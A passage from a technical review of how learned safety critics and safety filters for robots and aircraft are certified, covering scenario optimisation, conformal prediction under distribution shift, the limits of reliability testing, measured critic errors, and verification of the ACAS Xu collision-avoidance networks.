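This applies to the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier to check, and Yang and colleagues' method makes them easier by design. But unless P equals NP, we shouldn't expect any solver to work quickly on every critic.

Some more precise lower bounds on running time assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes a machine-checked, AI-generated proof that refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so those bounds no longer have that support. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands. The refutation does not automatically make critics easier to verify. Translating a network into 3-SAT requires many logical variables for the arithmetic on each weight and input, so a faster method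 for 3-SAT may still be slower than a solver that works on the network directly.

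## Certificates from random sampling

The proofs in the previous section become harder to find as a system gains state variables. With random testing, the number of trials needed to bound a failure rate depends only on that rate and the required confidence, so a humanoid robot needs no more trials than a cart. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because a small share of the covered states may still be unsafe and the designer doesn't know which ones.

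### Scenario verification

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, certify sets of starting states for critics trained with DeepReach, which fits a network to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. In their notation, higher values mean safer states. The network also supplies a safety policy that steers towards higher values. Their method uses *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample:

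1. Draw N starting states at random from the region of interest.
2. Simulate the safety policy from each one and record which runs fail.
3. Raise the threshold to the highest estimate among the failed starting states, so that the accepted set excludes them all.
4. Draw N new states from the accepted set, and repeat until a whole batch has no failures.

The procedure usually stops after three or four rounds, but it is sensitive to outliers. A single failed state with a high estimate can push the threshold up and remove many safe states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of the N runs from a given set fail, they choose a failure rate ε and a *confidence parameter* β such that

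Σ (N choose i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if each run fails with probability ε. A set whose true failure rate is above ε would therefore pass with probability at most β.

If no run fails, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, so N must be about ln(1/β)/ε. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1/β) is 36.8, so N is about 3.7 million. The simpler rule in the 2022 paper required about 7.6 million. Raising confidence by reducing β takes fewer extra runs than reducing ε by the same factor. Going from β = 0.05 to β = 10⁻¹⁶ takes only 12 times as many runs, while each tenfold reduction in ε takes ten times as many.

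### Split conformal prediction

Statisticians developed *conformal prediction* to put reliable error margins around the output of any predictor. The split version, applied to a safety critic, works as follows:

1. Set aside N examples that played no part in training, and give each a score. The score could be the amount by which the critic overstated safety.
2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. Let q be the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest.
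3. Subtract q from every future estimate.

If the new example is exchangeable with the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore exceeds q with probability at most 1%.

That 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true error rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in this example. An unlucky calibration set could easily result in an error rate of 1.4%.

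To certify a set of states, Lin and Bansal score each run by how close it came to failure and set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1). They prove that the conformal and scenario methods are equivalent. Scenario optimisation discards the k worst scores and keeps the largest of the rest, which is the conformal q. The cumulative probability of the Beta distribution also matches the binomial sum above term by term. The proof covers split conformal prediction in general, so switching to it from scenario optimisation can't reduce the number of samples this kind of certificate needs.

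### Three cars

Lin and Bansal tested their method on three simulated cars that must avoid one another. The cars' positions and headings make up nine state variables, too many for a grid. When they allowed no failures among about 3.7 million runs, they certified a set with a volume of 0.56 at 99.999% safety. Allowing some failures raised the volume to 0.81 but lowered the certified safety to 99.974%.

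The certified set grew by about 45%, while the permitted failure rate rose from 1 to 26 in 100,000. If the cars started from a random certified state 100 times a day, the lower rate would allow a collision about every 1,000 days and the higher rate about every 38 days.

They also tried retraining the critic on simulated outcomes, which helped most in a task where a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones. Before retraining, no set of states met a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, but afterwards a set with a volume of 0.19 did.

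Such comparisons need care because the binomial formula assumes that the designer fixed the set before drawing the sample. Trying M thresholds on the same sample can multiply β by M. This hardly matters at β = 10⁻¹⁶, but at β = 0.05, trying twenty thresholds can raise β to 1, which guarantees nothing. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) searches many thresholds on one sample. Its binomial sum also stops one term too early, at k − 1, so a sample without failures would certify any failure rate above zero.

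### What the probability covers

The failure rate ε is a probability over starting states drawn from a distribution the tester chose. The confidence parameter β accounts for the chance that the sampled states are unrepresentative. The policy, the time horizon and the simulator are fixed, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which verifies a neural safety filter for robots that interact with people, describes its conformal guarantees as "distributional rather than worst-case".

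The certificate also measures how often the safety policy succeeds, not how accurate the critic is at each state. It therefore supports a probabilistic guarantee but doesn't provide the margin e for the margin rule.

The choice of distribution is especially important for a gate. A gate typically lets another controller act until the estimate reaches the threshold, so the safety policy takes over near the edge of the certified set. If the critic's errors are concentrated there, a uniform sample of the whole set will understate how often takeovers fail.

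In the earlier example with 10,000 states, the policy visited the bad state 5,000 times as often as the test data did. If failing states are also 5,000 times as common in deployment as in testing, a certified failure rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes 5%. To keep the rate at 1 in 100,000 despite that shift, the tester would have to certify a rate of 1 in 500 million, which takes about 18 billion runs without a failure at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

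### Certifying the policy that will run

A gate's threshold affects which states the system visits, so calibrating the gate can cause a distribution shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same effect in robots trained on human demonstrations.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, deal with this by calibrating twice. They first simulate the safety policy from sampled states, measure how much the critic overstates safety, and set the gate's threshold accordingly. They acknowledge that the new threshold may invalidate this calibration. They then freeze the whole system, run it from new starting states, and use the lowest safety margin in each run to certify complete runs. This certificate covers the policy that will be deployed, provided the starting states and the simulator match deployment.

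Any later update to the policy requires a new certificate or an extra margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old threshold to account for the difference between the old and new policies. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the offset is a constant multiplied by the largest difference between the two policies. The constant limits how strongly a change of policy can affect the scores and, like the Lipschitz constant K, can't be established from samples alone.

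### Reweighting for a known shift

If the designer knows how much more or less common each input will be in deployment than in calibration, weights can restore the conformal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by the density ratio between deployment and calibration, and takes q from the weighted scores. The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift, and 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. With the correct weights, this rose to 90.8%.

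Weights reduce the effective number of samples, which a common rule of thumb estimates as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample. Suppose the deployed system spends half its time in states that make up 1 in 10,000 of the calibration data. Those samples have a weight of 5,000 and the rest about 0.5, so 3.7 million runs are equivalent to about 1,500 unweighted runs. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, that many runs without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 2.5%, rather than 1 in 100,000.

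The method requires the true density ratio, and the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard version assumes the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. A gate whose threshold is set from those data breaks this assumption. The paper derives weights for some such cases, but the designer still has to know how the learner's choices change the distribution.

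### Thresholds for a limited shift

Density ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, instead choose a limit on the size of the shift and raise the threshold until the guarantee holds for every distribution within that limit. The result depends heavily on how the designer measures the shift. The table compares a limit on the density ratio with limits on two other measures:

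- The chi-squared divergence is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1.
- The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the formula for this case.

| Failure rate in calibration | Worst case, density ratio at most 5 | Worst case, chi-squared at most 0.01 | Worst case, total variation at most 0.01 |
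|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.046% | 1.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 25% | 8.1% | 6% |

A total variation distance of 0.01 lets 1% of the probability move anywhere, including onto states that always fail. That makes little difference to a 5% failure rate, but it can increase a rate of 1 in 100,000 about a thousandfold. Certificates for very low failure rates therefore need a limit on the density ratio or something close to it.

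The guarantee fails if the real shift exceeds the limit. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible limit from existing data but call this part of their method heuristic. A policy trained to exploit a gate's mistakes could produce a shift unlike any variation in those data.

### Thresholds that adapt in use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the error level after every step with the rule

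α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, λ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise. Each error makes the next margin wider, and each success makes it slightly narrower. Whatever the data, the long-run share of errors approaches α.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use this rule to set a gate's threshold. They call the result a soft safety guarantee. The term is accurate because, with their usual target of α = 0.2, 1,000 steps without an error followed by 240 errors in a row would still satisfy the average.

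The rule also counts errors in a form of the Bellman residual, which the method checks after each step, rather than errors in the critic's estimates, which matter most. The residual can be zero even when the critic is badly wrong, as in the two-state example.

In the harder test, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the critic itself rated it unsafe.

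| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold clearly improved on the fixed one by this measure, but both gates kept the car from reaching most of its goals. Much lower targets would be impractical. If α were 1 in 100,000, the error level started at that value, and λ were 0.05, as in the simpler test, the rule would block the task policy for about the first 1,400 steps. An error soon afterwards would block it for nearly 100,000 more, or about half an hour at 50 decisions a second. During that half hour, a safety policy that the method does not certify would be in control.

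In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) also estimate changes in the machine's dynamics, such as changes in friction, while it runs. This can make the predictions themselves more accurate after a shift, but the safety target is again a long-run average cost.

### Why no method can cover every input

Ideally, a designer would have a guarantee for the particular state the machine is in, not just one that holds on average across states. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

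They restate an earlier theorem about methods that guarantee 95% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. If inputs vary continuously, the prediction intervals of any such method must have infinite expected length. As with the hidden spike in the lower bounds on uniform accuracy, outcomes at inputs very close to the one in question could be completely different without affecting the sample, so the method has to allow for almost any outcome.

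A method can satisfy the requirement and still be useless for a deployment gate. For example, it could ignore the data, return the full range of possible values 95% of the time, and return an empty interval otherwise.

A weaker aim is a guarantee for every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the total. An overall certificate already provides some protection, because a group's failure rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of inputs. If the overall rate is at most 1 in 100,000, a group with a 1% share has a failure rate of at most 0.1%. For a 0.01% share, the limit is 10%, and for a share below 0.001%, the certificate gives no limit. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this bound if the guarantee has to cover every possible group.

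A tester can get better guarantees for groups of starting states chosen in advance. The tester could divide the states into 100 types of situation and certify each separately, but at 1 in 100,000 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ this would take about 370 million runs in total, all without a failure.

Groups of similar inputs are another option. For groups defined by distance from a central input, Barber and colleagues show that simple division remains the best possible approach until the number of samples reaches about half the number of dimensions. This result uses a slightly stronger definition of coverage. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so the threshold is about 75,000 samples.

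A certificate may also not separately cover the group of actions that a gate accepts. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies rules that decide who should receive a treatment. Its method guarantees that the probability of a person being both treated and harmed is at most α. If α is 5% and the rule treats 10% of people, as many as half of those treated could be harmed. Scenario verification avoids this problem by sampling only from the accepted set, so its failure rate applies to accepted states.

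### Failure rates too low to test

Some machines need failure rates far below 1 in 100,000. By the failure-free formula, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) of testing at β = 0.05. A thousand machines running continuously would take 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, even if it happened by chance.

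Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that if testers start with no opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another t hours without one. If all failure rates are treated as equally plausible at the start, the probability density of a rate x after t hours without a failure is t × e^(−xt). At rate x, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−xt), which averages to one half under that density.

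Simulation makes the number of hours manageable. Ten thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could cover 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. The simulator's accuracy then becomes the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it leaves out something that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least one per 10 million hours, a hundred times the target, and more simulated runs would not reduce it.

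Testers usually have other evidence, which Bayesian methods can combine with test results. Suppose a design analysis justifies 90% confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a failure, and nothing is known about the failure rate if it does have one. After t hours of testing without a failure, testers using *conservative Bayesian inference* assume the least favourable rate for a faulty system, which is slightly more than 1/t. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a much lower one would do less harm. The expected failure rate is then at most 0.039/t, compared with 1/t for testers who start with no opinion.

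| Prior confidence that the system has no faults | Failure-free hours for an expected rate of 1 in a billion hours | Time needed by 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion about the failure rate | 1 billion | 1,140 years |
| 90% | 39 million | 45 years |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 4.2 years |

Prior evidence can therefore make the testing practical, but the conclusion depends on how well the designer can justify the prior. For a small system with known dynamics, a machine-checked safe set could support high confidence, and the remaining doubt would mostly be about whether the equations describe the real machine. A critic that reads camera images has no such proof, and engineers would struggle to justify even 90% confidence that it has no dangerous errors. Experience with an earlier version counts only as far as the new version behaves the same way, and retraining can change a network's output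 on any input.

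## Experiments that measure the errors of learned critics

Researchers can test a critic by comparing its estimates with known values, or with what happens next in a simulator. A single state with a larger error than claimed refutes an error bound, but these tests can't prove a bound, because the worst-case error may be larger than any error they find. If 10,000 randomly drawn states all have errors below 0.05, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of states have larger errors, but the test doesn't limit how large those errors could be.

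### Failures that a theorem did not prevent

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues introduced Conservative Safety Critics, the method that deliberately biases risk estimates upward, in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). Training adds a term that raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The gate then draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold.

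Their theorem says that after each policy update, with high probability, the chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the limit the designer sets, ζ is a sampling error, and δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. ε is the most that the new policy's actions change expected failures in any state, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of risk. The theorem does not bound Δ, and calculating it requires the true values. If the critic underestimates risk on average, Δ is negative, and at γ = 0.99 the bound rises by 100 times the size of the underestimate. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term equals 1,400ε, so ε must be below about 0.00002 to keep that term under 0.03, the value of χ in the main experiments.

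In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw failures when they set χ to zero. They blame this mainly on the network's approximation error early in training, which they say the theory cannot account for precisely. Failures fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Some were unavoidable, because the critic needed examples of failure to learn to predict it. Failure counts alone can't separate these causes, so later studies that compare estimates with true values are more informative.

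### More data and larger errors

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, made this comparison under a controlled shift. For each of six simulated tasks, they trained a policy and a value network in the usual way. They then used the network's last hidden layer as features for a new linear critic, which they fitted to logged data. The features were therefore well suited to representing the policy's true values. The log always contained 1 million transitions from the policy under evaluation, and they added transitions from random behaviour. The table gives the root-mean-square error for two simulated walking robots when the critic was fitted by solving the Bellman equation with least squares.

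| Random transitions added | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values average 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d, so the largest errors are about 5% of the average for Hopper and about 20% for Walker2d. These values are rewards rather than costs.

The shift was mild, since even with 2 million random transitions, the policy's own data made up a third of the log, so the concentrability coefficient C was about 3. In the earlier bound, that multiplies the error by at most √3, or about 1.7, if the residual stays the same, but the measured errors grew by factors of 7.7 and 4.9. This is probably because completeness failed, even though the features suited the policy's true values, and the random data made that failure matter more.

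In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the random data with 1 million transitions from a weaker policy and used fitted Q-evaluation. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, including one in which the weaker Walker2d policy was only about 10% worse than the policy under evaluation. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimates could not reliably show which was better.

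Wang and colleagues also gave the methods an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best of five regularisation settings after comparing the results with the true values. They tested only linear critics on fixed features, and a network that keeps adjusting its features might do better or worse. They add that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked well here because so much of the log came from the policy itself.

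### Missed falls on uneven ground

Ju and colleagues measured how often their fall predictor for a simulated four-legged robot failed under new conditions. They trained it on flat ground with randomised physics, then tested it with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. The predictor combines the more pessimistic predictions from five networks. They compared it with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, and scored both on the last five steps (a tenth of a second) of each episode.

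| Predictor | Unsafe episodes rated safe, flat | Uneven | Safe episodes rated unsafe, flat | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | 8.0% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeFall | 16.8% | 24.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The change of terrain more than doubled the new predictor's rate of missed falls. The predictor missed fewer falls than SafeFall but raised more false alarms. It also gave earlier warnings, about 30 steps before a fall on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall.

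Ju and colleagues also report that their predictor was right 62% of the time on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, but the error rates in the table imply an accuracy of at least 76%, whether they are shares of all episodes or of each type. The accuracy and error rates therefore can't all use the same definitions, so the increase in errors from flat to uneven ground is more informative than any single rate.

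### Predicted and realised cost

For safe learning from logged data, the most direct test of a critic would compare the cost it predicted for each run with the cost that followed. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that accuracy matters more for cost critics than for reward critics, which only have to rank actions correctly. A cost critic that underestimates can make an unsafe policy appear to be within its budget. The paper notes that logged data can cause such underestimates, so it adds a multiple of the disagreement among several critics to their average estimate.

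Benchmarks usually score only the realised cost, scaled so that the limit is 1. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares five methods on a standard collection of logged datasets. On PointButton1, a simulated navigation task, average costs ranged from 0.58 to 4.31. The paper's own method averaged 0.79, which is within the limit, but the spread was 2.10. If the spread is a standard deviation, some results must have exceeded the limit, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a method that met a tight cost limit on six of seven further tasks, and the next best method met it on five.

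These scores show whether the finished policy met its limit on average, but not why a policy missed it. Training may have failed to reduce a cost that the critic estimated correctly, or the critic may have underestimated the cost, and only an underestimate would undermine the margin rule.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does compare estimates with true probabilities of reaching a goal without a failure on the way. Estimates from the ordinary discounted Bellman equation were too low, and a correction factor removed much of the gap. Discounting lowers the estimated probability, which is cautious when estimating success but too optimistic when estimating failure, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.99.

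In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a critic's predictions against a budget after deliberately shifting the test conditions away from those in training. Their gate compares each candidate action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget and lowers the probability of actions predicted to exceed it. In three of the five tasks, they trained with goals and obstacles near the centre and tested on 100 layouts with both near the edges. The agent could not sense the obstacles and had to learn their locations from experience.

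In the simplest of these tasks, the gate reduced average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and also increased reward. Average cost over the test runs stayed within most of the budgets tried. Violations occurred mainly at budgets close to zero, where a small error in the critic is enough to cause one. In a task with a simulated running robot, the gate reduced cost by 81% but also reduced reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that poor predictions of the next state made the gate too cautious there. A critic can therefore be accurate enough for a generous budget but not for the strictest budgets, which allow almost no failures.

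### Neural reachable tubes and grid solutions

For small systems with known dynamics, a grid solver can compute the value function almost exactly. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, 2025) used such a solver to check networks for a drone that moves vertically between a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart. The networks estimate the drone's smallest clearance over the next 1.2 seconds. They trained one network only on the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, one only on results from simulated control sequences, and others on both.

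Like Lin and Bansal, they then used conformal prediction to find the largest set of starting states they could certify as at least 99.9% safe. The grid solution shows that 26.2% of states are truly safe.

| Training | Root-mean-square error | Share of states certified |
|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 2.79 | 0% |
| About 10 million simulated values only | 0.64 | 0% |
| Both, without updating the simulated values | 0.48 | 20.0% |
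| Both, with updates during training | 0.09 | 24.6% |

The true clearance can never exceed 1.5 metres, and the first network's error is larger than that. Feng and colleagues note that such networks can be far from the true values even when their training loss looks low, which is why relying on an average residual is risky.

Average error is a poor guide to how much can be certified. In the middle rows, reducing the average error from 0.64 to 0.48 increased the certified share from zero to about three quarters of the true safe set. A few badly overrated states can shrink the certified set more than many small errors. The network also supplies the safety policy, and a noisy network can steer the drone badly even from a state it rates correctly.

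The largest comparison used a system with 40 state variables. The network trained on both sources had a root-mean-square error of 0.08 and recovered 97% of the true set, while the network trained on the residual alone had an error of 3.4 and recovered 38%. Feng and colleagues could compute the true solution because the system splits into small problems that can be solved on a grid, so the result may not hold for a robot whose 40 variables all interact.

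The test on a model racing car with seven state variables used simulated runs instead. A controller trained by imitation left the track in all 30 runs. With the learned filter, all 30 runs of 25 seconds finished without a collision. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence. None of the models includes disturbances or errors in the dynamics.

### Policies that replace their filter

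Another way to measure the effect of learned errors is to train a network to imitate a filter, then remove the filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) did this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* for teams of simulated robots crossing a shared space. Their filter is a formula rather than a learned critic, so they could calculate the correct answer in any state.

When the filter was removed after training, an ordinary reinforcement learning policy collided in 98% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. The filter had corrected the policy's unsafe actions during training, so its critic learned to associate them with safe outcomes. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial states where robots were about to collide. Policies that used only local sensing then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter.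 The episodes covered six settings, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 1% for each setting, or 0.17% for the mixture of all six.

They also audited 75 policies. The filter limits how quickly a robot may approach an obstacle or another robot. The *residual* here is the amount by which a policy exceeds that limit. The table gives root-mean-square residuals for robots that can change speed instantly. The last two policies used other training methods, and the figures for each come from a single training run.

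| Policy | Robots | Difference from filter, artificial states | Difference from filter, in use | Residual in use | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 5 | 0.49 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.7% |
| Distilled, larger team | 16 | 0.49 m/s | 1.70 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 16.3% |
| Trained with safety rewards | 3 | 4.18 m/s | 3.39 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 22% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | 3.36 m/s | 3.47 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 100% |

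The first two rows describe the same distilled policies. Their error on the artificial states was the same in both tests, but moving to a larger team quadrupled their error in use and made collisions more than 20 times as common. A test on the training distribution could not have revealed either increase. The policy in the third row had a slightly lower average residual than the distilled policies but collided far more often. This can happen when a policy obeys the limit nearly all the time and breaks it badly for a moment.

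Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a robot starting with a safe margin can't collide with an obstacle while its residual stays below 0.225 m/s. The residual must stay below this limit at all times, so an average of 0.05 m/s doesn't establish that the condition holds. In the audit, all 724 collisions followed a large enough build-up of residuals. This was mathematically necessary, so the audit mainly confirms that the simulation matched the theorem's assumptions.

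They also flew three to five small quadrotors without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

### Searching for the worst input

Most of these studies average the critic's error over random states, even though the margin rule depends on the largest error. A search could instead look for the states where the error is largest. *Falsification* is a search for a starting state that leads to a violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that falsification needs to find only one such state, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space. It also scales better than formal proof and makes fewer assumptions about the network. Common methods include random optimisation and training a second program to cause failures.

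Yang and colleagues' robot-dog counterexample refuted an existing critic's rating of one state, which no number of successful runs from other states could reverse.

Givens and colleagues point out that the usual loss for neural reachable tubes penalises overestimates and underestimates of safety equally, so unsafe states rated as safe can be as common as safe states rated as unsafe. Their method, ConDR, mainly penalises residuals in the direction of overestimating safety. They compared it with two other methods on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, and it had the lowest rates of collisions and of unsafe states rated as safe in every setting tested.

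MADR, one of the other methods, includes a limited search for bad cases. During training, it simulates runs from sampled states, using the network's gradient to choose harmful disturbances, and penalises the network when a run fails from a state the network rated as safe. This looks for the worst disturbance from each sampled state, but finding the critic's worst input would also require searching over states.

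A thorough search that finds no large error does not prove a bound on the error, because an optimiser can miss a narrow spike like those in Berner and colleagues' teacher-student tests. Outside the spike, the optimiser has no slope to follow towards it.

### Errors smaller than the theorems allow

Some measured errors are far below the theoretical limits. With 1 million transitions from the policy itself, Wang and colleagues' Hopper critic had an error of 0.7% of the average value. At γ = 0.99, the earlier bound requires at least 4 million transitions, times a logarithmic factor, to guarantee an error of 5% of the largest possible value, even with perfect coverage.

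Gadipudi and colleagues' bound on collisions leaves an even larger gap. They measured a coverage constant of at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, by comparing the residuals in use with those on the artificial states. With a residual of 0.05 m/s, their formula then gives

0.83 × 0.05²/0.225² ≈ 0.04,

or a 4% chance of hitting a particular obstacle at any one step. Summed over an episode of 1,000 steps, this gives 41, which is uninformative for a probability. The measured collision rate was 0.7% per episode, for all obstacles and robots together.

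Part of this gap comes from the inequalities in the proof. One uses only the average squared residual, so it has to hold for even the most harmful pattern of residuals with that average. The proof also sums over steps, which counts each step as a separate chance to collide, although a robot that is safe at one moment is usually still safe a twentieth of a second later.

The test problems may also be easier than the worst cases the theorems cover. Wang and colleagues used features already trained on the task, and the largest system Feng and colleagues tested splits into small parts.

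The remaining possibility is that the tests missed the worst inputs. This matters most for a gate, because a policy trained to earn reward may later find those inputs. Repeating the same random test would probably miss them again, so a designer would need to search for them directly or test the policy after training it against the gate.

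## What is accepted as assurance in practice

Aircraft collision avoidance provides one of the best-documented attempts to certify a learned estimator of action costs. The case is unusually favourable because the network only has to reproduce an existing table. Engineers can compare the two entry by entry, which is impossible for most safety critics.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled how encounters between two aircraft unfold and computed a score for every advisory in every state. A state has seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advisory.

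In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that engineers wanted a network because the table was too large for older avionics hardware, where the limit is about 120 MB. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still leaves 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up more than 2 GB. A network with about 600,000 parameters takes up 2.4 MB.

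The network's root-mean-square error was 0.92, on scores with a standard deviation of about 18. It still chose a different advisory from the table's in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Networks trained with an ordinary squared-error loss matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they underrated the best advisory or overrated the others.

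In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had about 191 near mid-air collisions and the table about 232. But the network was 50 times slower to run, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one part of the table. They also revised the table and ran a larger test.

| System | Near mid-air collisions in 10 million simulated encounters |
|---|---|
| Revised table | 1,472 |
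| 45 small networks | 1,846 |
| Same, with a sudden jump in the scores handled by a formula | 1,564 |
| Same, also trained on the policy used in operation | 1,451 |

The first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table, partly because a penalty made some scores drop abruptly and the networks fitted those drops badly. Since a simple formula describes the penalty, the researchers removed it from the training data and added it back to the networks' output. The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

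### Falling back on the table

Simulated encounters can't rule out dangerous errors by a network between the tested states, as *Reluplex* points out about an earlier test with 1.5 million encounters. Its solver proved selected properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as how they respond to certain kinds of intruder, but did not prove that the networks agree everywhere with the lookup table they approximate.

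Damour and colleagues (2021) aimed for that broader agreement in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design keeps the parts of the table that the network fails to reproduce:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table.
2. For each box, use solvers to check whether every advisory the network can give inside it is also the table's advisory at one of the corners.
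3. Store the table's entries for every box that fails the check or that the solvers can't settle.
4. In flight, find the box that contains the current state. Use the stored entries if there are any, and the network otherwise.

This design only needs a proof that the network picks an acceptable advisory, which is a weaker requirement than a bound on the network's error in the scores. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must pick that one. In the others, it may pick any of the corner advisories.

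A fast solver settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers took another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Those runs covered only 304,000 boxes, because Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation. They say these speeds are usually the worst case, which is not a proof for all speeds. The space with variable speeds has about 36.8 billion boxes. If solver time grew in proportion, checking them all would take more than 600 years on the same computer.

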